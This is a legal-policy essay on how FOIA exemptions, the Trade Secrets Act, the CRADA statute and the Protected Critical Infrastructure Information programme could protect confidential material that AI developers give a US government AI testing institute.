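# Confidentiality rules of other regulators as models for government AI institutes

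## What does a developer hand over, and what protects it now?

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Within a year, seven jurisdictions had one or something close to it, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). The earliest institutes have no regulatory powers, so they cannot order a developer to hand over a model or stop its release. Developers therefore choose whether to provide much of what these institutes learn before a release.

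Rivals, litigants, thieves and sometimes other regulators would like to see the material a developer hands over, and a developer that doubts the institute's discretion can hand over less. But if the institute keeps too much secret, the public must take its findings on trust. Other agencies have faced this problem for decades, and three of their systems are possible models. The US program for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information covers security details that companies volunteer about power grids, water systems and the like. Bank supervisors treat what they create or obtain in examining a bank as confidential supervisory information. Drug regulators in the US, Europe and Canada receive clinical trial data from manufacturers, and each has its own rules for what stays secret and what becomes public. Whether AI institutes need to borrow from any of these systems depends on how well ordinary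 American law already protects what developers give them.

### CAISI and its five agreements

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its agreements with developers predate that name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

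CAISI tests models with developers' consent. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CIO Dive, the new agreements build on the earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, which brings the total to five developers.

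NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how these arrangements work. CAISI evaluates models before and after public release and does research with the developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a finished model refuses to help with, for example, a biological weapon, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Staff from other parts of government may join the evaluations and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

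Developers can learn about security problems in return for what they hand over. In 2025 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found such problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies then described the improvements they had made, according to NIST. Since the summer of 2026 CAISI has also taken part in a separate White House framework, under which the government asks for access to some models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

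### An example package

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model and gives CAISI four things:

1. **Access to the model with its safeguards reduced.** The testers can ask for things that the public version would refuse.
2. **A report of dangerous capabilities.** It sets out the developer's own tests of whether the model can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen, including the prompts that worked.
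3. **Security diagrams.** They show where the developer stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which people and machines can reach them, and how the developer watches for intruders.
4. **Figures on how far AI speeds up the developer's own research.** These might include the share of code that models write, or the number of experiments a team runs in a month with and without AI agents.

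The research figures are the closest to a typical trade secret, because a rival could use them to work out the size of the developer's lead and whether it is growing. Some of the capability report's contents would endanger the public if they got out, and a plaintiff could use the report as evidence that the developer knew of a hazard and released the model anyway. Security diagrams would be most useful to a thief, but they become outdated as the developer rebuilds its systems. Access to the model differs from any document because anyone with the login can make the model produce new harmful material on demand.

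The package could get out through a records request, a lawsuit, another agency, a departing official or a hacker. The risks from other agencies and departing officials are already easy to picture. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, where they would answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News reports that one director lost the job within days of his hiring in April 2026 and that his successor resigned a few months later. Results can also cross borders. In 2024 the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart, according to MeriTalk's account of Anthropic's description. None of this means that anyone mishandled information, but a developer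 that deals with CAISI should not assume that its material will stay in one secure place.

### Records requests: Exemption 4

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets any person, including a rival company, request federal agency records without giving a reason. The agency must release the records it has unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if the requester sues, the agency must justify its refusal to a judge.

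The act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and controls. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets CAISI's testers query the model over a network, the government may hold no copy of the model for anyone to request. It would still hold the testers' logs, the model's answers and the notes on both.

For the rest of the package, the main protection is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that the government got from someone else, if that information is "privileged or confidential". For 45 years from 1974, courts generally decided whether information was "confidential" by asking whether its release would cause the submitter substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. Disputes over competitive harm became arguments between economists. From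 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington applied an easier test to information that companies volunteered.

The Supreme Court dropped the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual stores took in through the food stamp program. The lower courts ordered release because they did not think the grocers would suffer substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed them and gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

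The Justice Department, which advises other agencies on FOIA, filled that gap with *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* and a companion *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* is confidential. An agency first asks whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. If so, it asks whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality. If the government gave none, the information still counts as confidential unless something at the time suggested that the government would publish it. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* explains this reading for contractors.

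Most of the example package easily passes this test. No developer publishes its network diagrams or detailed research figures, and an agreement with CAISI presumably requires confidentiality. The capability report is slightly less protected, because developers publish summaries of capability tests when they release a model, and anything in those summaries is no longer private.

Exemption 4 gives CAISI's own findings only limited protection. It covers information "obtained from a person", and a federal agency does not count as a person for this purpose. If CAISI's staff run their own tests and write down that the model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, the government has produced that information, so Exemption 4 protects it only to the extent that it repeats or reveals something the developer supplied. Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation, and Exemption 1, which protects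 properly classified material, may also help. But these exemptions do not exist for the developer's benefit, and the developer has no control over their use.

Congress further restricted withholding in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, which a practitioners' guide in Briefing Papers (2022) lists among the changes that drastically altered this area of law. Even when an exemption applies, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. This requirement can revive some of the argument about competitive harm that *Argus Leader* seemed to end.

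A current example of the records route is a suit filed on September 1 for documents about the White House framework, which Protect Democracy announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), 28 of them were messages to AI developers naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government invoked Exemption 4, among other grounds, because it had derived those names from confidential customer lists that the developers had submitted. Protect Democracy wanted the government's rules, but the records it requested also contained information about the developers' customers. The refusal is only the government's position so far, but it suggests that agencies will readily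 use the exemption when the submitter is an AI developer.

### Exemption 3 and the need for a secrecy statute

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold whatever another federal statute specifically protects, provided that the statute either leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite the exemption by its paragraph number. Exemption 3 usually protects a submitter more reliably than Exemption 4, because the judge asks whether the statute qualifies and whether it covers the record, which leaves less to argue about how carefully the company guarded the information or what an official said when receiving it.

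But Congress must first have passed such a statute. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists those that courts have accepted, including statutes that cover tax returns, merger filings, patent applications, and the locations of significant caves. Another, section 7306 of title 15, lets NIST withhold information when it investigates a building failure if its director finds that disclosure might jeopardize public safety. Congress has passed nothing similar for NIST's evaluation of AI models, although the same reasoning would apply to a report on how to get a pathogen recipe out of a model.

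### Criminal penalties, notice and suits to stop release

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not themselves prohibit its release. That prohibition comes from a criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905). A federal officer or employee who discloses a company's trade secrets, processes or similar business information "to any extent not authorized by law" faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses the job. Courts have read the act as covering at least what Exemption 4 covers. If that exemption allows an official to withhold a developer's research figures, the act therefore generally requires the official to do so, unless some other law authorizes release.

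Those last words weaken the act. It forbids only disclosures that no other law authorizes, so it sets no secrecy standard of its own, and the appeals court in Washington has held that it does not qualify under Exemption 3. The Justice Department's list does not include it. The act also may not cover former officials. It applies to someone "being an officer or employee", whereas the statute on tax secrecy expressly names former employees too. A former CAISI scientist who took the security diagrams to a rival might face prosecution under the general laws against stealing trade secrets, and any nondisclosure agreement would still bind him, but the Trade Secrets Act is a doubtful basis for charging him.

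A company also needs to know that a release is coming. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in June 1987, requires agencies to give pre-disclosure notice: a warning to the submitter, with time to object, before they release confidential commercial information under FOIA. For a developer dealing with CAISI the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. The developer marks the sensitive parts of what it submits.
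2. Someone files a request, and the agency concludes that it may have to release some of the marked material.
3. The agency notifies the developer, which explains in writing why the exemption applies. Under an older text of the Commerce Department's rule, *Disclosure of Government Information*, a submitter had seven working days to do so, and the department treated silence as consent.
4. If the agency still means to release the material, it tells the developer so before doing it.
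5. The developer can go to court.

The department's current rule, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), also requires it to promptly tell the submitter when a requester sues to force disclosure. Agencies can skip the notice in some situations. Another agency's rule in the eCFR does not require it when, for example, the agency has already decided to withhold the information or the submitter's marking is obviously frivolous.

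The right to go to court comes from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, which sold vehicles to the military, had given the government data about its workforce and sued when an agency proposed to release it. The Supreme Court held that FOIA gives a company no right to block disclosure, and that the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, gives it no right to sue. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside agency action that is contrary to law, including a release that breaches the Trade Secrets Act. This kind of case, called a reverse-FOIA suit, can stop a planned release, but it can't prevent a disclosure that has already happened through a leak or a hack.

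### Does the cooperative research statute apply?

An existing secrecy rule could fit CAISI's work fairly well. Since 1986, federal laboratories have been able to sign cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, in which the government contributes staff, equipment or facilities but no money, and an outside partner contributes its own resources. The U.S. Code's *Cooperative research and development agreements*, section 3710a of title 15, protects two kinds of information on different terms.

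Information that the partner provides gets the stronger protection. Under paragraph (c)(7)(A), no trade secret or confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtains from the partner "shall be disclosed", and this protection has no expiry date. Courts accepted section 3710a(c) as an Exemption 3 statute in 1996 and 2002, and the Department of Justice lists it as one. American disclosure law offers no stronger protection for the developer's capability report, diagrams and research figures.

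Paragraph (c)(7)(B) covers the results of the research itself and provides some of the protection that Exemption 4 lacks. If a result would have counted as confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory's director may, but need not, protect it, even from FOIA, for up to five years after its creation. The agency can authorize up to 30 years, but only if it determines that the nature of the information could reasonably require longer protection "to reach commercialization". Congress added the longer period in the 2021 infrastructure law, as the Department of Energy's *Interim General Guidance Regarding Up to Thirty-Year Protected CRADA Information* explains, and the statute gives nuclear technology as its example.

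That test suits a reactor design but not a finding that a model can help with a nerve agent, which nobody plans to commercialize. Five years is therefore realistically the longest that most of CAISI's own results can be protected. That is enough for many of them, since the model will be obsolete long before then. But a working laboratory protocol, or a technique for defeating safeguards that carries over from one generation of models to the next, stays dangerous however old it is.

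It is uncertain whether CAISI's agreements count as CRADAs, but there is a good argument that they do. The statute defines a CRADA by its substance, as "any agreement" under which a federal laboratory and an outside party pool resources for specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. NIST is clearly a laboratory under the statute, and its May 2026 announcement describes collaborative and "targeted" research with the developers. The definition excludes procurement contracts, but CAISI is not buying anything.

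On the other hand, a court might regard the testing of a finished product as a service and not as "specified research or development efforts". The name of an agreement also carries some weight. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing data without exposing it, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) calls it a CRADA. Six weeks later the announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI used only the word "agreements", and the 2024 documents were memoranda of understanding. CAISI can evidently sign a CRADA when it wants to. The texts of the five developers' agreements do not appear to be public, and they may contain a clause that settles whether section 3710a applies. Without one, a developer has a decent argument that it does, but would want more certainty when handing over its security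 diagrams.

### Where the protection runs out

Nearly all of these rules concern disclosure to the public, but a FOIA exemption is not a privilege against producing evidence in a lawsuit. Someone who sues the developer, claiming that its model helped an attacker, can demand the capability report from the developer itself. The judge may restrict who sees the report, but ordinarily will not reject the demand merely because the report is commercially sensitive. The plaintiff can also subpoena CAISI. Agencies have procedures for resisting such demands, but these exist mostly to spare agency staff and protect agency deliberations, so a developer cannot count on them. No statute keeps material out of litigation because it was given to CAISI for testing.

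There is also no general rule limiting what the government may do with the package once it has it. Such a limit is called a use restriction, and FOIA, the Trade Secrets Act and paragraph (c)(7) of the CRADA statute all lack one. NIST is in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. If the diagrams showed that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights, these laws would not stop the bureau from acting on them, provided that it received them lawfully. Many people would say that the bureau should act, but a developer's lawyer might still advise against sending the diagrams. How often that happens is unknown. Developers have cooperated on the present terms in more than 40 evaluations, many on models with weakened safeguards, but the number of evaluations does not show what information was left out.

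The disclosure statutes do very little to protect against hackers. That protection depends on how CAISI stores what it receives, how soon it deletes it, and whether the most dangerous material ever leaves the developer's machines. The agreements and security practice determine these things, as well as which other agencies may see the package and whether CAISI's promises bind officials who move to the White House. NIST stated in May 2026 that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. Such terms can change with a department's leadership, as they did between 2024 and 2026.

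## How does the critical-infrastructure programme protect what firms submit?

The government would like to read a water company's study of how an attacker could poison its supply, but the company would rather nobody else saw it. Since 2002, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act has protected such documents by forbidding their release under FOIA, limiting what officials may do with them and restricting their use in civil lawsuits. A developer dealing with CAISI lacks these protections. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the program through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Information that the program has checked and accepted becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII).

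### Why Congress passed the act

Congress wrote the act the year after the September 11 attacks, as part of the law that created DHS. Private companies owned much of the country's power, banking and telephone networks, and the new department needed to know where these were weak. Stevens (2003), in *Homeland Security Act of 2002*, summarized the concerns industry had raised with congressional committees. Companies feared that FOIA requests would be embarrassing and expensive and that rivals would get their secrets. They also worried about state records laws, antitrust claims if they compared problems with one another, and lawsuits, for example if a company passed on a suspicion about a piece of equipment before anyone had properly tested it.

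Civil liberties groups replied that Exemption 4 already covered confidential business information. They had a good case on FOIA, because the federal appeals court in Washington had applied an easier test for withholding volunteered information since 1992. But Exemption 4 does not apply to lawsuits or state records laws, which were a large part of what industry wanted fixed.

The administration first proposed a short clause exempting volunteered information about infrastructure vulnerabilities from FOIA. A House committee expanded it into a full set of limits on disclosure and use. Meanwhile, a Senate committee approved a narrower bill with no protection from civil suits and no criminal penalties. It also did not protect records that a company had submitted to meet a legal requirement or to get a grant or permit. The full Senate never considered that bill. According to Stevens, Congress adopted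 the House version on an accelerated schedule and paid relatively little attention to the FOIA provisions. President Bush signed it on November 25, 2002.

### One report's path through the program

Suppose a privately owned water utility has commissioned a study of how an intruder could take control of its chlorine pumps. The procedure for submitting it is in part 29 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006). DHS (2006) issued the final rule that September to replace an interim one, and CISA's 2022 revision, published in the Federal Register, made only technical changes. The study would go through these steps:

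1. **Submission.** The utility labels the study with an "express statement", a set text to the effect that it is volunteering the information and expects protection under the act. An authorized person also signs a certificate that the content is not customarily public. The utility can send everything by mail or through the secure website described in CISA's *User Guide PCIIMS eSubmission* (2024). It has to go to the PCII Program Office or to an official whom the program has designated. A study that goes anywhere else in government gets no protection from the act.
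2. **Presumption of protection.** The study has full protection from the moment the office receives it. If the paperwork is defective, the office tells the utility within 30 days, and the utility then has 30 days to fix it.
3. **Acknowledgement.** Within 30 days the office confirms receipt and assigns a tracking number.
4. **Validation.** The program manager decides whether the study meets the legal definition. The rule sets no deadline for this beyond "as soon as practicable". If the office is inclined to refuse, it explains why and gives the utility 30 days to respond.
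5. **Marking.** The office marks the study as PCII, and the marking and identification number have to stay on every copy.
6. **Access.** Under the conditions in DHS's *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, a reader must have completed training, have homeland security duties and need to know this particular information. Anyone who is not a federal employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The utility can withdraw the study at any time before a final refusal. If the office refuses, the utility chooses whether to have the study returned, have it destroyed or leave it with the government without protection. A company that is unsure whether its document qualifies therefore risks little by asking. The program manager can also declare a category of information protected in advance, and anything in that category then counts as validated when it arrives.

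The protection extends to what officials write using the study. An analyst who quotes it, or refers to the utility in a way that a reader could recognize, must also mark the new document as PCII. A more general document needs no marking. DHS can therefore warn other utilities, or the public, about a weakness in a common type of pump if it conceals the source and any proprietary details. If the study leaks, the program must tell the utility, unless that could hamper an investigation or damage a security interest.

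PCII status has no expiry date and ends only if the utility asks in writing or the office finds that the information was already customarily public when the utility submitted it. If the utility scrapped some pumps ten years ago, a study of them would still be PCII. This is simple for the submitter, but it leaves the government protecting a growing amount of outdated information.

### What the act protects the report from

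Section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024) exempts the study and the utility's identity from FOIA. The section qualifies under Exemption 3, so nobody has to show that release would harm the utility. If DHS shares the study with a state emergency office, state records laws do not apply to that copy. The office cannot pass it on without the utility's written consent, and can use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute a crime.

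**Civil lawsuits.** If the utility submitted the study in good faith, neither a government body nor a private party may use it "directly" in a civil action without the utility's written consent. The act does not define "directly", but the regulation defines it broadly, covering use as evidence at trial or in pretrial discovery and including drafts and copies that the submitter kept. Read literally, this definition would let a company keep its own copy of a damaging study out of a lawsuit by sending the study to DHS.

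But *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information*, CISA's guidance for companies, says the protections "apply only to the information in the hands of the government", which is hard to reconcile with the regulation. A court would have good reasons to prefer this narrower reading. The act expressly preserves other lawful ways of obtaining the same information, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. DHS stated in 2016 that nobody had successfully challenged the act's protections, but also that the few state courts to discuss them had done so only as a secondary issue. Courts had therefore done little to test the bar on civil use by then, and a company's lawyer should not treat it as settled.

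Federal employees may use the study only for the purposes of the act, which are infrastructure security, analysis, warning, recovery and any "other informational purpose". The act makes exceptions for criminal investigations and prosecutions, and for disclosure to Congress and its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Under the regulation, agencies also may not use PCII for "collateral regulatory purposes" unless both the program manager and the submitter agree in writing. If Environmental Protection Agency staff read the study through the program, the agency could not use it to fine the utility.

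This is a use restriction, which FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act lack. Stevens, writing before DHS had issued any rules, thought the bar on civil use did not cover regulatory and enforcement actions. She may have been right about that provision, but regulators who receive PCII now face a separate ban in the regulation. The act's own wording about purposes is vaguer, so a company that relies on the explicit ban depends partly on a rule that DHS could change without Congress.

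**Loss of privilege.** Giving a document to an outsider can forfeit a legal privilege or trade secret status, but submitting it under the act does not. If the utility's lawyers had commissioned the study and attorney-client privilege covered it, the privilege would survive. The act also exempts submissions from the rules on ex parte communications, which in formal proceedings require officials to put private contacts with an interested party on the public record.

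A federal officer or employee who knowingly discloses the study without authority faces the same penalties as under the Trade Secrets Act. Those penalties do not cover contractors or state and local officials, according to GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006), so the program relies on contracts and on agreements under which states apply their own laws. Under section 674, the act creates no private right of action, so if an official leaked the study, the utility could ask for a prosecution but could not sue under the act for its losses.

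### What falls outside the act

The information must first be about security. The act covers information about threats to critical infrastructure, its ability to resist attack, and operational problems to the extent they relate to attack or similar interference. "Critical infrastructure" means systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition is broad, and whether an AI developer fits it is a separate question.

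The information also must not be customarily public, but the regulation never treats information about the security of a system or facility as public. It protects "business sensitive" material in a submission too, even if nobody could show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

To be protected, a submission must be voluntary, meaning that DHS has not used legal authority to compel it. Only DHS's powers count, so a submission could qualify even if another agency could demand it. The U.S. Code excludes statements that a company submits for a licensing or permitting decision or during a regulatory proceeding. DHS has interpreted this exclusion as covering only what a company previously submitted to DHS itself. It even treats an application for one of its own security grants as voluntary. Another exclusion, for securities lawsuits, covers certain filings with the Securities and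 Exchange Commission and bank regulators.

A company cannot use the program to escape a reporting duty. If an environmental law requires the utility to report how much chlorine it stores, sending the figure to DHS does not satisfy that law, and the act does not protect the report to the environmental agency. Any agency or private person who lawfully obtains the same facts another way may use them in any lawful manner. An inspector who finds the faulty pump controls on a site visit can act on what she saw, even if the utility had already described them to DHS.

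### The Santa Clara case

A dispute over a map tested what happens to the submitter's own copy. Santa Clara County, California, sold copies of a digital base map of its land to buyers who signed nondisclosure agreements. In 2006 a transparency group, the California First Amendment Coalition, requested the map under the state's public records law. The group estimated that parcel data for the whole county would have cost about $250,000 at the county's prices. The county refused the request and argued in court that DHS had validated the map as PCII.

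The county lost. Justice McAdams (2009), in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, wrote for the state appeals court that federal law distinguishes those who submit information from those who receive it. The act overrides state records laws for information "provided to a State or local government", but the county had provided the map to DHS. The regulation, too, mostly addresses bodies that receive PCII. The court added that if the map really were PCII in the county's hands, federal law would have strictly limited how the county, which was selling the map, could use it.

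The county also argued under state law that disclosure would endanger the public, because the map showed the lines that carry water from the Hetch Hetchy reservoir. A mapping specialist from a working group organized by DHS answered that the map showed only the strips of land over the pipes, and that anyone could find these from other sources. The court ordered the county to release the map and left the lower court to decide only costs.

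Robert Nakamae, a lawyer for the county, told CP&DR, a California planning publication, that the ruling opened a "gaping loophole" in federal law, since anyone could now get protected information from whoever had submitted it. He was right about public bodies. A city-owned water department that sends its vulnerability study to DHS may have to give its own copy to a resident who asks, unless state law exempts it. Private companies are less exposed because public records laws do not generally apply to them. The decision binds only California courts, but CISA now draws the same distinction in its guidance and warns state and tribal bodies that their original records may remain open to the public.

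### Could a company hide a hazard by submitting it?

Critics of the act feared that it would let companies hide evidence of danger. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Reporters Committee warns of severe restrictions in homeland security bill*, quoted Senator Patrick Leahy on neighbors harmed by drinking the water. In March 2003 senators proposed a bill that would have removed the bar on using submitted information in civil cases, let state and local records laws operate more freely and protected whistleblowers (Congressional Record, 2003), but it did not pass.

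Suppose the utility's study also mentions that a corroded tank has been leaking chemicals into nearby wells. Under the act, the leak should not qualify as critical infrastructure information, because it has nothing to do with an attack or anything similar. But the pages about the leak might be protected along with the rest of the study. The regulation also protects material that explains the security information or puts it in context, and a reviewer who is looking for missing statements may not separate the leak from that material.

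Even if the whole study became PCII, the utility would still have to make any report that environmental law required. The House committee wrote that the act "does not protect information required under any health, safety, or environmental law". The enacted text is narrower. It provides only that submission does not count as compliance and that the act does not block other lawful ways of getting the information. Still, a regulator could inspect the tank and act on what it found. DHS could give the study to Congress, or to prosecutors if the leak was a crime.

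A DHS employee alarmed by the study would have fewer options. The regulation allows disclosure to the department's inspector general, and Stevens concluded that whistleblower law would probably protect an employee who went to the inspector general, the government's Special Counsel or Congress. An employee who took the study to a newspaper would risk prosecution. In 2012 Congress added protection for whistleblowers who disclose information they obtained independently, but this does not help someone whose only source is the submission.

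The neighbors would lose most. They could prove the contamination by testing their wells, but to prove that the utility had known about the leak, and for how long, they would want the study itself. They could demand the utility's copy in the ordinary way if CISA's guidance is right, but they could not use even that copy if the regulation's definition holds. The act's requirement of good faith might have let a judge reject a submission made to hide evidence, but under the regulation validation "conclusively" establishes good faith. An office that sees only what the company sends it therefore effectively decides a question that a court would normally decide after hearing both sides.

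The objection therefore has more force against the regulation than against the act. Adams (2006), in *DHS Fails to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, similarly argued for the watchdog group OMB Watch that the final rule allowed misuse by companies. She wrote eleven days after DHS issued the rule, so this was a prediction. The Santa Clara case came fairly close to confirming it, because a submitter with a financial interest in defeating a public request tried to use validation to do so. The court stopped it, but on grounds that apply to a public body's records and not to evidence in a private lawsuit.

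### Did companies use the program?

GAO examined the program in its second year of operation. Between February 2004, when the office opened, and January 2006, it received 289 submissions:

| Outcome by January 2006 | Submissions |
|---|---:|
| Validated as PCII | 266 |
| Rejected | 14 |
| Still under review | 8 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |

The office received about a dozen submissions a month from the whole country, even though it had distributed thousands of brochures and fact sheets and discussed the programme in more than 30 trade articles. It validated 92 percent of them. Most of the rest lacked an express statement or did not meet the legal definition.

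The government made little use of the information it received. About 750 people had taken the training, most of them at DHS, but the department had issued no alerts or warnings based on PCII. Its intelligence office did not consider the material essential, because its analysts worked on immediate threats and PCII mostly described weaknesses. The National Security Agency used PCII once, in research on a computer incident, and told GAO that the information had not changed the conclusions.

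Two cases are more encouraging. By officials' own accounts, the government received specific information that it would otherwise have gone without. DHS's cybersecurity staff said that, without the act, owners would not have provided some information that was important to investigating an incident. The Federal Emergency Management Agency learned that a state would not share some information unless someone could protect it. The state submitted it through the programme, and the agency used it to develop advice on dam security.

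Few companies took part. Some doubted the legal protection because DHS had not yet finished its rule and no court had upheld the act. But many of their reasons had little to do with the strength of the statute. DHS had not told companies what information it wanted or how it would use it. Companies could not control which federal officials saw their material, and they had to send everything to DHS even if they already had a trusted contact at another agency. They also saw little benefit from sharing, while the risks were obvious.

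DHS later addressed several of these complaints. According to GAO, the 2006 rule allowed other agencies to receive submissions on DHS's behalf and introduced the categories that count as validated on arrival. DHS also published explanations of what it collected and why, and accredited four states to receive PCII. GAO marked all four of its recommendations as implemented, but this doesn't show that companies shared more as a result.

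The 2006 figures are too old to show how many companies submit information now. The program was still running in June 2024, when CISA published a guide to the submission website and a notice about registering users of its infrastructure database (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports mixed assessments of the government's wider partnerships with infrastructure companies, some of which attracted little interest while others helped build active communities. It also notes that the Trump administration eliminated the earlier legal framework for confidential discussions in those partnerships in 2025. PCII has its own statute, so a utility can still submit a study on the terms Congress set in 2002.

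## Do critical-infrastructure secrecy laws already cover AI developers?

To get PCII protection for its package, a developer would have to meet the act's definition and submit the material to the right agency. Its security diagrams have a fair chance of meeting the definition, but most of the other material does not meet it, and CAISI is the wrong agency. A newer law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is less strict about who receives the information, but it covers only technical details of cyber threats and defenses, and it expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. The government has nonetheless cited that law in a pending lawsuit as a reason to keep its own rules for testing AI models secret.

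### Is an AI developer critical infrastructure?

PCII must concern the security of "critical infrastructure or protected systems". The eCFR defines critical infrastructure as systems whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on the country. The government's official infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, do not include AI. But the definition does not mention sectors, so a developer could qualify without a designation if losing its systems would have that impact.

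An episode from June 2026 somewhat weakens the case that these laws cover AI developers. On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, issued a directive to Anthropic. Within ninety minutes, public access to two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, was suspended worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The bureau lifted its controls on June 30. Officials presumably did not expect the suspension to cause the country a debilitating loss. But customers could still use other models, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if an attack took down everything a large developer runs.

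The test is also a poor fit for the theft of weights. A thief who copies a model leaves the original running, so nothing has been incapacitated or destroyed. Weights can therefore be very dangerous if stolen without being critical infrastructure. A developer would have a stronger case if it argued that its customers depend on its service and that an attacker could shut it down.

A developer could also argue that its model is a "protected system". The definition, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers any service or computer-based system, including software, that "directly or indirectly affects the viability of a facility of critical infrastructure". If an electricity company relied on a model to run its control room, the model and the servers it runs on could be a protected system even if the developer was not itself critical infrastructure. This is probably the developer's best argument,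 and it gets stronger as utilities and hospitals use AI for more of their work.

### Which parts of the package would qualify?

If the developer's systems pass that test, the security diagrams easily fit the statute's definition. In PocketLaw's copy of the statute, the definition covers a potential "compromise" of a qualifying system by computer-based attack, including unauthorized access to communications and data systems. The diagrams would therefore qualify even if they concern theft rather than an outage.

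The capability report is harder to classify. If one page records that the model found a flaw in a controller used in water-treatment plants and broke in through it, that page might qualify regardless of the developer's status, because it describes a potential attack on critical infrastructure. A score on a general hacking test is much more doubtful. It shows what the model can do, not how secure any particular system is, and if the PCII office accepted it, it would struggle to refuse any fact about a capable model. The pages on pathogens have an even weaker claim to protection, because a pathogen attacks people. A developer could reply that an epidemic would overwhelm hospitals, but by that reasoning nearly any threat to the public would count as a threat to infrastructure.

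Figures on how much AI speeds up the developer's research are unrelated to any attack. The developer might attach them to the network diagrams as supporting business information, but a careful reviewer would reject them, because knowing how many experiments a team runs in a month does not help anyone understand a network diagram.

The act protects information about protected systems, not the systems themselves. The model might be a protected system, but access to it is not really information. The testers' own notes on what the model did would count as PCII only where they drew on material that was already PCII.

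### Does giving it to CAISI count as a submission?

The act protects information that a company submits to a "covered Federal agency", which Counsel Stack's *6 U.S.C. § 671* defines as the Department of Homeland Security. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the act does not protect diagrams that a developer emails to CAISI, even if they fit the definition and carry the required statement. Inviting a DHS employee to join the evaluation would not help unless the program had designated that person to receive submissions.

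DHS could solve this by designating someone at CAISI to receive submissions. Or the developer could send the diagrams to the PCII office, where CAISI's testers could read them if they had taken the training and had homeland security duties. Staff who test whether a model can attack computer networks could arguably meet the second condition, but a specialist in measurement seems less likely to.

Either way, the developer would have to be careful about what it sends directly to CAISI. If an engineer answered a tester's question by sending CAISI a second copy of the diagrams, the government could treat that copy as ordinary information. Testing involves many such questions, so the developer and CAISI would need to change how they work as well as file a form.

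The arrangement could still be worthwhile for the diagrams, because the ban on using Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) for collateral regulatory purposes would stop the Bureau of Industry and Security from basing an enforcement case on them without the developer's consent.

### The proposal to designate AI

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector broadly enough to include data centers, chip design and manufacturing, and platforms that deliver AI to customers, as well as developers' models, weights, and evaluation and alignment systems.

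A designation would give the sector a lead federal agency and officially define which companies belong to it. ARI also wants bodies where companies and government can coordinate, and security standards written for AI. It asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, and to fund more sharing of threat information and more security research.
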